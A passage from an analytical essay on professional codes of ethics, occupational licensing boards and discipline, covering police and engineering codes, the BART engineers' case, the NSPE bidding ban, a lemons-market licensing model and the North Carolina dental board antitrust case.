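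Members also owe duties to different people. They might have to report dangers to protect the public, keep an employer's or client's secrets and follow their instructions, and avoid criticising colleagues or undercutting their prices. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault in a colleague's design may have all of these duties at once. Many codes put the public first on paper, but what members do in practice depends heavily on who handles complaints and what penalties they can impose.

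### Who can complain, who decides and what the penalty is

The 1957 code of the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP) is a pledge of fewer than 300 words. The State of Maine's *Law Enforcement Code of Ethics* appears to keep the original wording. The officer promises to serve mankind, respect constitutional rights, keep his private life "unsullied", never use unnecessary force and never accept gratuities. He also promises to keep confidential matters secret unless his duties require him to reveal them. This protects victims and informants, but an officer who has seen a colleague beat a suspect could also take it as a reason to keep quiet. The pledge includes no promise to report colleagues, no procedure for complaints and no penalty for breaking it.

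Any penalty for violating a police code of ethics has to come from the officer's employer or the state. The Saint Paul Police Department's *Law Enforcement Code of Ethics* is binding on all the department's sworn officers. Under the Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *The Law Enforcement Code of Ethics* (2020), trainees should take the code as an oath, and an officer who violates any part of it can lose certification if a state commission so directs. That is a severe penalty for violating a list of ideals, because officers can't easily know in advance what the commission would count as a violation.

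The IACP itself had trouble deciding what kind of code it wanted. It adopted a longer one in 1989, but, according to a history printed with the IACP's *Police Code of Conduct*, some members disliked its length and others missed the idealism of the old one. In 1991 the association brought back the 1957 code with slight revisions and kept the newer text under another name. The IACP's *Policing Code of Ethics* (2024) adds a promise to intervene when colleagues commit "unjustifiable acts" and a promise to cooperate with all legally authorised agencies. Taken literally, the second promise could cover a civilian review board with legal powers. (In England, a national college issues the police code instead of a chiefs' association.)

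The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) gives American engineers a much clearer duty to speak up. As Unger quotes it in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, an engineer regards his duty to the public welfare as "paramount" and notifies the proper authority of conditions that endanger public safety. A Board of Ethical Review made up of engineers interprets the code, and members can bring charges against other members. But a voluntary society can do little more than expel a member, since state boards issue the licences. In the 1970s the NSPE had 69,000 members, while the country had about 325,000 registered engineers and more than 750,000 engineering graduates. Most engineers could therefore ignore the society's code unless their state board had a similar rule.

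The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society for people who work in computing. Under its code, the public good should be the central concern in all professional computing work. Members may need to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act on a risk, but the ACM tells them to assess the situation carefully first because "capricious or misguided" reports can do harm.

Individuals can send the ACM a complaint about a member, naming the provision they think the member broke. The ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics decides the case, and a person it sanctions has thirty days to appeal to another ACM committee, with new material. The society treats violations as inconsistent with membership. SIGCHI, its group for human-computer interaction, lists further penalties such as bans from events, elected offices and awards, some of them for life. These bans could badly damage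 an academic's career but would mean little to a programmer who never goes to conferences. Employers may not hear about them. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reports that some people want the society to disclose more about the violations it finds.

None of the three associations can stop anyone from working in the occupation. Breaking the police code can bar someone from police work in Arkansas, but only because the state gives the code that force.

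### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it and could open the full text.

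Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers based seven on questions developers posted in an online forum and adapted the rest from an earlier study of business students. In one dilemma, a developer could either take code home on a personal hard drive to keep working on it or stay late at the office.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any of the 11 dilemmas. In the hard-drive dilemma, 84 per cent of the professionals in each group chose to stay at the office. Among students, there was still no significant difference when the researchers counted only those in the code group who had opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

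Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Judging from the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have written the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Nineteen students mentioned the real scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that infamous cases may teach developers more than a code does. This is plausible, but students who follow such news may already be more careful.

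The experiment measured what people said they would do, not what they did. With about fifty professionals in each group, the researchers would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one developer's mind in ten. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. The most important limit is that nobody could complain about a participant or punish one. The result is a reason to doubt that a code changes behaviour when people read it once and nobody enforces it, as might happen with an oath for AI engineers, but it provides little evidence about codes with penalties.

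Earlier research was mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several studies of simulated decisions, mostly in other fields, in which people behaved better when there was a code. They also list studies that found no significant effect, including the one they adapted. One study of information systems employees found that codes had little effect on computer abuse, and that employees' tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment and several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. That view is too strong, because some studies did find an effect. No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment with other developers.

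Donahue (1992), in *Crisis in Police Ethics*, argues that a code becomes binding when the people under it have come to agree on its norms. To reach agreement, they need to be able to put themselves in one another's roles and communicate in both directions, and police bureaucracy hinders both. Donahue therefore expects more professionalisation to produce an effective code, provided that it gives officers real autonomy and self-regulation.

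This fits the history of the 1957 code, which an association of chiefs adopted for officers who already worked under detailed rules from above. But officers with more autonomy might not agree on the norms the public wants. In Philadelphia and New York, the leaders officers had elected fought hardest against civilian review. If such officers had written a code together, they could have followed it closely, and it could still have discouraged them from giving evidence against one another.

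### The three BART engineers

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system, or BART, is a commuter railway around San Francisco whose builders wanted computers to control the trains. Westinghouse won the contract for the control system in 1967, and a consortium of three large engineering firms directed the project. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, came to believe that neither BART nor the consortium was equipped to oversee Westinghouse's work. According to Unger, Hjortsvang wrote his superiors five memos, the first in 1969 or earlier. In one report he predicted that once the system was in full operation, a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average.

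Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang, sent similar memos, and his managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". In another department, Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer, complained about careless installation and testing.

In November 1971 the three engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a BART board member. Helix told the press about the dispute, and in late February 1972 the board voted by a large majority to support BART's managers. The managers found out who had gone to Helix and dismissed all three engineers in early March, without giving written reasons. According to Hjortsvang, whose account appears in a chapter by the engineering writer Gordon Friedlander, the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

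BART began carrying passengers that September. Three weeks later, a short circuit in a transistor made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train overran the Fremont station, and several passengers were hurt.

Bruder belonged to the NSPE's California affiliate, the California Society of Professional Engineers. Just before the board meeting he had telephoned its president, William Jones, who asked members of the local Diablo Chapter to look into the matter. They concluded that the engineers were essentially right. BART's top managers refused to meet the society, so in June 1972 it sent a report to the California State Senate. The legislature's own investigation started from that report, and several independent studies broadly confirmed the engineers' concerns. Legislators had the power to investigate but needed engineers to tell them where to look, so in this case a professional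 body strengthened external oversight.

The society did much less for the engineers themselves. It took tentative steps towards a court case on their behalf but never followed through. In November 1972, a month after the Fremont accident, some of its officers accused the Diablo Chapter of unethical behaviour for investigating BART. They cited an ethics code provision against criticising other engineers. Jones, who had asked for the investigation, was one of the accusers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, according to Unger's encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*. But the society dropped out of the dispute around the end of the year, apparently because of pressure from members who worked for the consortium.

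Roy Anderson, one of the chapter members who had investigated, later concluded in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) that engineering societies probably could not protect people who follow their ethics codes and warn the public.

A second society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), became involved later. Hjortsvang was a senior member, and in 1973 Unger published an account of the case in the newsletter of an IEEE committee. The committee asked the institute to intervene in the engineers' lawsuit against BART, and in January 1975 the institute submitted a brief to the court. It urged the court to treat protecting public safety as an implied term of every engineer's employment contract, so that an employer who dismissed an engineer for protecting the public would be breaking the contract. It did not take the engineers' side on the facts.

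BART offered to settle soon afterwards, and the engineers, who had sued for $885,000, accepted a reported $75,000. They needed the money, and they had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. Because of the settlement, the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument, although lawyers have used it in later cases.

In 1978 the IEEE gave each of the three engineers a $750 award and created a procedure for members to seek help if employers punished them for ethical conduct, but this support did not last. Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, recounts that from 1997 the institute's leaders closed its ethics hotline, stopped giving members ethics advice and ended its legal support fund. In 2005 they barred its ethics committee from disputes between employees and employers. Elden suspects that some directors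 wanted to protect employers, but this is a guess by a retired member who was campaigning to restore the support. Unger was not neutral either, because he had led the effort to get the IEEE involved.

Even allowing for their sympathies, the BART case shows fairly clearly where a code helps. The code gave Bruder a reason to call his society and the society a reason to investigate. It could not protect his job, and both societies had members on the employers' side. Software engineers may be no better off. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) say in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* that an employee who wants to expose unethical AI development has very few options.

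### Rules against criticising colleagues

The provision that Jones and his colleagues used against the Diablo Chapter has a long history in medicine. The American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, drew heavily on *Medical Ethics* (1803) by Thomas Percival, an English physician who had begun writing rules after a dispute among the staff of a Manchester hospital. Under the American code, a physician who gave a second opinion had to avoid hints that might damage the patient's confidence in the first physician. If two physicians quarrelled, other physicians were to arbitrate, and everyone was to keep both the quarrel and the decision from the public, partly because publicity might discredit the profession. Yet physicians had a duty to warn the public about quacks, who were outside the profession.

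Rules against criticising colleagues had a respectable purpose. Physicians competed for patients and could gain by running each other down, and patients had little means of telling an honest warning from a sales pitch. But patients of a dangerous physician badly needed a warning, and other physicians, who were best able to give it, had promised not to. A rule against only false or malicious criticism would have dealt with most of the problem with much less harm to patients. The broader rule also makes outside scrutiny less likely to begin, since an investigator who never hears of a bad practitioner has no reason to ask for the records.

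### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

Some codes protect colleagues from price competition as well as criticism. In July 1964 the NSPE adopted a section of its code that banned competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before the two could discuss fees. If they could not agree, the client could start again with another engineer. If a client asked a member for a price before choosing an engineer, the member had to try to get the procedure changed and, if that failed, withdraw from the job.

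The federal government sued in 1972 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The society defended the ban as a safety measure. It argued that an economical and efficient design takes difficult and expensive testing and calculation, and that engineers who had to offer the lowest price would do less of it. The resulting structures would be wasteful for clients and dangerous to the public. The argument about waste was at least plausible. Engineering fees were about 5 per cent of construction costs, but the engineer's work could determine 50 to 80 per cent of the cost of a structure, so a client who saved a little on the fee could lose far more on the building.

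The Supreme Court rejected the defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", considering only whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress settled whether competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act. The society's defence worked only if the ban kept fees higher than they would otherwise be, so it confirmed the government's case. Justice John Paul Stevens called the defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

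The Court also refused to make an exception for work that affects public safety. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm, so an exception for dangerous products would have left little of the law in effect. An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exemption. Individual clients could still choose an engineer without regard to price, and Congress had told federal agencies to do roughly that. But the society had made that choice for every client, novice or expert, and for every project, simple or complicated.

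The society's exceptions made the safety argument less convincing. Until 1968 it let members bid for work abroad where local law or practice required it, and from 1972 it allowed price quotations for some research and development. Justice Harry Blackmun was more willing than the majority to let courts consider other benefits of a professional rule. Even he thought this rule was far too broad, because it stopped several engineers from quoting prices to the same client even when the client had given each engineer complete information about the project.

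The trial court never examined whether competitive bidding had led to unsafe work, because it considered the ban illegal either way. The decision therefore shows that the ban restricted competition, but not whether it made any structure safer. The trial court did find that the society and its members actively policed the ban by contacting other members and prospective clients, although the society denied ever enforcing it. The society's California affiliate had been much less persistent in defending three engineers who acted on the public safety clause of the same code, though suing a railway costs much more than telephoning a member about a bid.

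The final order barred the NSPE from stating or implying in any official opinion, policy or guideline that competitive bidding was unethical. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on this point because the order stopped the society from publishing its views (Vile, 2009, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*). The society could still ask the trial court to permit a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, which would have dealt with dishonest engineers without preventing clients from comparing prices.

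## Licensing and the boards that grant it

The National Society of Professional Engineers could at most expel a member who broke its code, and he could go on working as an engineer. A licensing board can make that a crime by revoking his licence. The state gives the board this power, but in most licensed American occupations the board members are themselves licensed in the occupation they regulate.

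### From the statute to the loss of a licence

A legislature creates a licence by passing a statute that defines an occupation, bans anyone without a licence from practising it, and sets up a board. It then leaves most of the work to the board. Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025) notes that there is no government "Bureau of Hair Braiding". *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) counted 1,790 state licensing boards. They control whether and how almost 30 per cent of Americans work, and about 78 per cent of the boards have explicit power to make rules.

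North Carolina's dental board has eight members, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six must be practising dentists, and the state's other dentists elect them. Dental hygienists elect the seventh, and the governor appoints a "consumer" as the eighth. No public official can remove an elected member. Electing a board is less common than having the governor choose it, according to *Choosing the Gatekeepers* by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group critical of licensing boards.

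Applicants for a licence usually have to complete a course of study, gain experience or pass an examination, which the board may write itself. In 2015 a hearing aid company sued Tennessee's board for hearing aid specialists, whose members wrote, administered and scored the entry test. The company claimed that only 10 per cent of its employees passed, while people who worked for board members did much better. This is only the company's account, but most businesses would object to competitors marking their job applicants' exams.

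Licensed practitioners must renew their licences at intervals and pay a fee. Some boards also require further training, but few make experienced practitioners retake the entry test, so Kessel's complaint that licensing guarantees training but not continued performance still applies. Because of the fees, boards typically bring in more money than they spend, so they cost the state little.

The board can also take a licence away. It investigates a complaint, brings charges and decides the case, and a practitioner who loses can no longer work legally in that state. (Decertification does the same to a police officer.) In North Carolina the charges against a dentist are a public record. The board has to hold open meetings and file an annual report with state officials, and state law suspends the board if it fails to file. A journalist or legislator who wants to check on dentists therefore has more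 information than if the state didn't license them.

The board has much less power over people without a licence. It can ask a court to stop someone from practising dentistry unlawfully, but so can any resident of the state.

### How a minimum standard can rescue a market

Economists have a good argument for licensing in markets where customers cannot judge quality. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car for sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though some buyers would gladly pay the sellers' price if they could judge the cars' quality.

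An invented example shows how a minimum standard can stop this. Suppose a town has many boiler repairers, whose quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Better repairers have better offers elsewhere, so a repairer of quality q will not work for less than q. Customers value the work at 1.5q, so every repair would benefit both sides. But customers know only the average quality of the repairers who are working. There are more customers than repairers, so customers bid the price up to what an average repair is worth to them.

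If everyone worked, average quality would be 0.5 and customers would pay 0.75. Repairers better than 0.75 would then leave. Average quality would fall to 0.375, customers would pay about 0.56, and more would leave. This would continue until nobody worked, because at any price p up to 1, the repairers who accept it have an average quality of p/2, and their work is worth only three-quarters of p to customers.

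If the town licenses only repairers with a quality of at least 1/3, the average quality among them is 2/3, so customers will pay 1. Even the best repairer will accept that price, so all the licensed repairers stay. The licence removes the repairers whose presence was driving the others out, without making anyone better at repairing boilers.

| Minimum quality | Who works | Price | Average gain per working repairer | Total surplus |
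|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | – | – | 0 |
| 0.2 | From 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | From 1/3 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | From 0.6 to 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

A repairer's gain is the price minus the least he would have accepted. The total is calculated with the number of repairers in the town, working or not, set to 1. If customers could see quality perfectly, the total would be 0.25, so a minimum of 1/3 recovers most of what the town had lost. A minimum of 0.2 is too low to keep the best repairers in the market.

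### Why members may want the bar too high

A minimum quality of 0.6 is too high for the town but better for the repairers who can meet it. Average quality rises to 0.8 and the price to 1.2, so each remaining repairer gets 0.2 more for the same work, and their average gain doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. (The 0.33 in the table is the average for everyone who works under the lower standard, including the repairers whom the higher one excludes.) The total surplus falls from 0.22 to 0.16 because far fewer repairers are working. Those with a quality between 1/3 and 0.6 lose their living, although customers would have valued their work at more than it cost.

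If the repairers licensed under the lower standard voted on whether to raise it to 0.6, the proposal would pass, since 60 per cent of them would keep their licences and earn more. Its supporters could truthfully tell the town council that the new standard would raise the average quality of repairs.

In this example, customers pay exactly what an average repair is worth to them under either standard, so the excluded repairers bear the whole loss. Real customers would often lose too. Some would have been happy with a cheaper, less skilled repairer, and others would go without a repair or try it themselves.

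Leland worked out the general theory in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979). He found that a minimum standard can raise welfare in a number of cases but is not generally the best possible solution, and that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought other policies, such as certification, would probably do better. In the invented town, a high certificate for repairers above 0.6 and a basic one for those between 0.2 and 0.6 would let both groups work, at different prices. The total would be 0.24, more than any single licence could achieve.

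These results depend on the assumption that better sellers need higher prices to stay in business. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, assumed instead that suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs, meaning that what they give up by selling falls. He agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon, but found that the market does not always supply too little quality and that licensing is not always desirable. A legislature therefore cannot conclude that customers need licensing to protect them just because they are badly informed.

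Akerlof listed licensing, guarantees, brand names and chain restaurants among the institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality. He also warned that "concentrations of power" could develop in such institutions, with bad consequences of their own. A licensing board has power over every competitor in the state, while a garage that offers a guarantee gains little power over other garages.

### What happened to quality

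The best evidence that licensing can protect people comes from childbirth. In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with a midwife, who often had little formal training. States and some cities began to license midwives in different years and with different rules. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used these differences to study the period from 1900 to 1940, and estimated that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 per cent.

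The laws may also have modestly reduced infant deaths. In the 2016 version of the study, the possible reduction was among nonwhite infants, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality*.

A strength of the study is that it counts deaths instead of hours of training. The main risk with the design is that a state that began to license midwives may have improved public health in other ways at about the same time. The result also supports requiring a licence more than it supports self-regulation, because it does not show whether midwives, physicians or civil servants should have run the scheme.

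Home repairs look quite different. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large website where people post jobs such as plumbing or painting and choose among the professionals who respond. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015 and hundreds of types of work, according to JLC's *Research*, a report in the building trade press. The site checked licences and noted this on the professional's profile, but the timing of the note varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The researchers could therefore test whether customers became more likely to hire someone once the note appeared.

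*Consumer Protection in an Online World* found that customers cared much more about reviews and prices than about whether a provider was licensed, and an independent survey of consumers confirmed this. The paper also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same kind of work. In the working-paper version, stricter rules went with less competition, higher prices and no improvement in customer satisfaction.

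This is fairly strong evidence that the licences had little effect on customers' choices, but weaker evidence that they did not improve safety. A customer may give an electrician five stars and have a fire two years later because of bad wiring. Some customers may also have ignored the licence because they assumed that the law already kept unqualified people out. The comparison between states is weaker than the one based on the timing of the notices, because states with strict licensing also differ in many other ways.

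In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to weigh the benefits of licensing against its harms. They studied occupations that some states license more than others, and estimated that licensing raises wages but reduces employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which offset about 80 per cent of the higher prices. Overall, though, licensing reduced the value that the occupation creates for workers and customers together by about 12 per cent. Workers bore most of this loss, largely because of the training they had to complete. This suggests that licensing did improve quality, or at least customers' confidence, but not by enough to make up for the harms.

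Allensworth cites Kleiner's earlier estimate that licensing costs American consumers $116 billion to $139 billion a year. That estimate instead measures what customers pay licence holders through higher wages, so most of it is a transfer and not a net loss.

### Why the answer depends on the occupation

The findings on midwives and home repairs are compatible. In a report for the FTC, *The Costs and Benefits of Occupational Regulation*, Cox and Foster (1990) argued that licensing may help when customers cannot evaluate a service and a bad one could have serious consequences, as in emergency health care. A woman in labour could not easily compare midwives, and a bad choice could kill her. But someone who hires a painter can read reviews, look at the walls afterwards and hire somebody else next time.

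The effect of a licence also depends on how much training people already have. Many midwives had almost none before the laws, so even a modest requirement could change what they did. An extra year of training for an occupation that already requires three will probably do much less. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate also comes from occupations that only some states license. Every state licenses physicians, so comparing states can't show what would happen if anyone could perform surgery. It would be a mistake to apply their average loss to surgeons, or to use the study of midwives to defend a licence for painters.

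Licensing can also harm workers in ways that a study of customers would miss. Cato Institute's *Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* argues that licences often do not transfer between states, and that licensing laws keep some people out of work even after they have completed the training and paid the fees. Cato is a libertarian think tank that campaigns against these boards, but both problems are plausible.

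All this fits the test Arrow proposed in 1963 for choosing between licensing, certification and doing nothing. But legislatures often have to make that choice on the occupation's own advice, and then appoint its members to decide how strict the rules should be.

### Who sits on the boards

Allensworth read the statutes behind all 1,790 boards and recorded who had to sit on them. She counted only boards that enforce licences with requirements for education, experience or an examination, and left out certification and simple registration. For 1,515 boards, or 85 per cent, the law required a majority of members to hold a current licence from the board. Some of these boards license several occupations, such as dentists and hygienists. For 1,239 boards, or about 69 per cent, the law required a majority from a single occupation.

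She then read hundreds of sets of minutes from more than eighty boards and found that licence holders often had more control than the statutes suggested. *Lay members*, who do not belong to the occupation, were often missing. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had a vacant lay seat for five years. By law, licence holders have only half the seats on North Dakota's physical therapy board, but they were the majority at its last five meetings because other members stayed away. New Jersey's board for court reporters is supposed to have six members, but at some meetings the only members present were two court reporters, who made the decisions.

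Voting rules can have the same effect. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board may not vote on licensing examinations. Four of the eleven members of Indiana's funeral and cemetery board may not vote on funeral directors' licences, which leaves funeral directors with a majority of the seven who can. Allensworth also found three boards whose membership appeared to break the law that created them, each time in a way that benefited licence holders.

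The minutes are a weaker source than the statutes. They cover about 5 per cent of boards, all of which had posted them online. Boards that post nothing could be better or worse, so the minutes cannot establish how common these problems are. Still, an outsider was able to discover from public minutes that lay members were absent, which would have been much harder with a private association.

A board with a majority of licence holders can still make good decisions, because licence holders know the work and a lay member may know nothing about it. The three public members of Texas's acupuncture board were an interior designer, a retired primary school teacher and the president of a construction company, and none of them claimed experience of speaking for consumers. Allensworth thinks states should fill these seats with people who have expertise in consumers' interests. Otherwise lay members are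 likely to defer to the professionals, as the civilian police commissioners in Los Angeles did to William Parker.

Allensworth thinks occupations that share a licensing board mostly fail to check each other, even when their interests conflict. Colorado puts architects, engineers and land surveyors on one board, and a builder who pays more to an architect has less left for an engineer. But the members vote together repeatedly, so an engineer who supports a restriction the architects want can expect their support for his own later. A physician on a board for chiropractors is a better check because she does not need the chiropractors' votes to protect her own licence. She may be protecting medicine's jurisdiction instead of patients, but she can at least follow the technical argument.

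Allensworth took this research further in a later book, also called *The Licensing Racket*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, which describes the book, lists poor enforcement among the risks of letting professions run their own boards. A board can be too hard on people who want to enter an occupation and too easy on those already in it, and its members may benefit from both.

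### The North Carolina dentists and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina's dentists began whitening teeth in the 1990s. Eight of the ten people who served on the dental board during the years covered by the later court case earned substantial fees from the service. By 2003, non-dentists had started to offer it more cheaply, some from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board. A few warned that customers might be harmed, but most were mainly worried about the low prices.

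North Carolina's dental board put one of its dentists in charge of investigating non-dentists who whitened teeth, and neither its hygienist nor its consumer member took part. Its chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists. From 2006 the board sent them and their suppliers at least 47 letters on official paper, ordering them to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its own licence holders. It wrote to mall operators suggesting that they consider expelling the whitening kiosks, after which non-dentists stopped whitening teeth in the state.

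The statute did not mention teeth whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed it. The board could have proposed a formal rule that whitening counts as dentistry, which a commission appointed by the legislature would have reviewed, or sued the kiosk owners and had a judge decide what the statute meant. By sending letters, the board achieved its aim without involving the commission or a judge, and the Court thought that state officials may not even have known what the board was doing.

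The FTC brought a case against the board in 2010. It rejected the board's argument that the ban protected the public, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was safe. It ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to tell the recipients that they could ask a state court for a ruling.

The board's main defence was that it was part of the state. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court had held that the Sherman Act does not apply to a state's own restrictions on competition. Under a 1980 test, private groups acting under state law can share this immunity if the state has a clear policy of restricting competition and state officials actively supervise what the group does. The Court later excused cities from the supervision requirement, because voters can remove their leaders and a city has little reason to join a private price-fixing scheme. The dental board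 argued that, as a state agency, it should not need supervision either.

The Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board by six votes to three in February 2015. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board needs active supervision by the state to be immune from antitrust law if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers are "active market participants" in the occupation it regulates. Calling the board a state agency made no difference, because its members still had a private interest in keeping competitors out. Kennedy thought professional ethics and self-interest can blend in ways that even the people involved find hard to notice, and he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

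People's tendency to believe what benefits them explains more about professional self-regulation than a theory of deliberate cartels does. A dentist who has trained for years may sincerely believe that only dentists should work on people's teeth, but he would probably believe it less firmly if it lost him money.

The Court said that a supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must have the power to veto or change it, and must not be active in the market. A power of review that officials never use does not meet the supervision requirement.

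Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the Court had misread *Parker*. The raisin scheme in that case had also given producers a decisive say, since it took effect only if 65 per cent of them approved. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since they first created them, and he thought this sensible because a dental board made up of accountants, though less likely to favour dentists, would know very little about dentistry.

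Alito was right that a board needs dental knowledge, and the ruling let states keep dentists on the board as long as someone without a stake in the market reviewed their decisions. The case shows that a board with a plausible claim to protect patients can also use its authority to exclude competitors from a service the FTC found safe. It did not test whether North Carolina's licence made dentists better at their work.

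### How states responded

The decision affected far more than dentists, since Allensworth's count implied that at least 1,515 boards probably needed supervision and few states provided any. Within about two years, thirteen boards had faced antitrust suits. A company that offered medical consultations by telephone challenged a Texas rule requiring doctors to see patients in person first. In North Carolina, physical therapists sued the acupuncture board, which had ordered them to stop using needles to treat muscle pain. A man who auctioned toy trains online sued the Pennsylvania auctioneers' board, which had fined him $1,500 for working without a licence.

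If a board loses immunity, a court can decide whether its rules restrict competition unreasonably. The rules are not automatically illegal, but if the court finds that they are, board members may be personally liable for three times the damage. The states warned that the risk of liability would deter good people from serving. The Court replied that states could pay for members' defence, and left open whether members might have some other protection from damages.

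States could keep their immunity by supervising the boards or by changing who sits on them. Georgia chose supervision, passing a 2016 law that gave its governor the power and the duty to supervise licensing boards and to approve or veto their rules. Allensworth wrote in 2017 that most states had not acted quickly enough to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Proper supervision of licensing boards is expensive because someone has to read and understand many decisions. Colorado's Department of Regulatory Agencies, which already reviewed licensing rules for efficiency, had almost 600 full-time employees, but it would still have needed a new law before it could veto a rule. In some states, a legislative committee could not supervise the boards without a constitutional amendment.

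Changing a board's membership looks easier, but a state can do it and still leave the profession largely in control. Nurses are not a majority on a board of four nurses, two physicians and two consumers. But if five members are enough for a meeting, the four nurses can meet with one physician and have a majority. Allensworth therefore argues that courts should count the people who vote on a decision. The FTC would go further and treat a board as controlled by the profession if the other members habitually defer to the professionals. The FTC's test is closer to how power works in practice, but a state could hardly know in advance whether its board would pass.

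Both reforms deal with boards that restrict competition. They do little for a patient whose dentist should have lost his licence, because a board that is too lenient with practitioners does not usually violate the Sherman Act.

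## How occupations discipline their own members

A patient whose dentist has damaged her teeth can complain to the board that licensed him. The board then has to accept the complaint, investigate it, hold a hearing, choose a penalty, defend the penalty on appeal and publish the result. A case can end at any of these stages, and the patient may never learn why.

### From a complaint to a published penalty

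The board's staff first check that the accused holds a licence and that the complaint, if true, describes a broken rule. Many violations are never reported, because patients often don't know that anything went wrong and colleagues who do know may keep quiet. Boards that regulate employees depend heavily on reports from employers. In Texas, school superintendents made about three-quarters of the 15,656 reports of misconduct by educators in the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Dallas Express' *Texas Watchdog Shows How Much School Misconduct Enforcement Has Grown*. The state recorded 11,318 investigations that year. Some of the other reports were still pending, and some did not meet the threshold. Comparable figures for doctors and police are hard to find.

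An investigator then collects records and interviews witnesses. Cases end at this stage when the evidence is weak, a witness will not testify, or the board has too few staff to pursue them.

Professional discipline differs most from a court case at the hearing. A judge or jury decides most legal disputes in America, but Allensworth and Gallagher point out in *Doctors Playing Lawyers* that members of the accused's own profession usually make the first decision about discipline and always make the last one. Nearly every medical board has a majority of physicians.

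Penalties range from a reprimand to loss of the licence, and they may be slow to come even after a clear finding of guilt. Massachusetts gives police departments 90 days to finish an internal investigation but sets no deadline for punishing the officer, and some departments have taken years. In August 2026, a state commission was considering a 60-day limit, according to a news report quoted in *Mass law enforcement misconduct news, Aug. 24-30* (Quemere, 2026).

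Usually only the practitioner can appeal to a court, not the person who complained. In Delaware, the findings of the state's police standards commission, Delaware POST, become final only after the appeal deadline has passed. The commission then posts summaries online with the officers' names. Other boards publish much less. According to Allensworth's *The Fallen Professional*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Tennessee has searchable records of discipline for health workers and lawyers but not for accountants, funeral directors or estate agents. A family choosing a funeral director there can't easily find out whether the board has ever punished him.

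### When a penalty deters

A rule deters someone who weighs up the consequences if *p* × *F* ≥ *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from breaking the rule. If an accountant can gain 100 by approving false accounts and would lose 400 if punished, the chance of punishment must be at least 100/400, or 25 per cent, to deter them.

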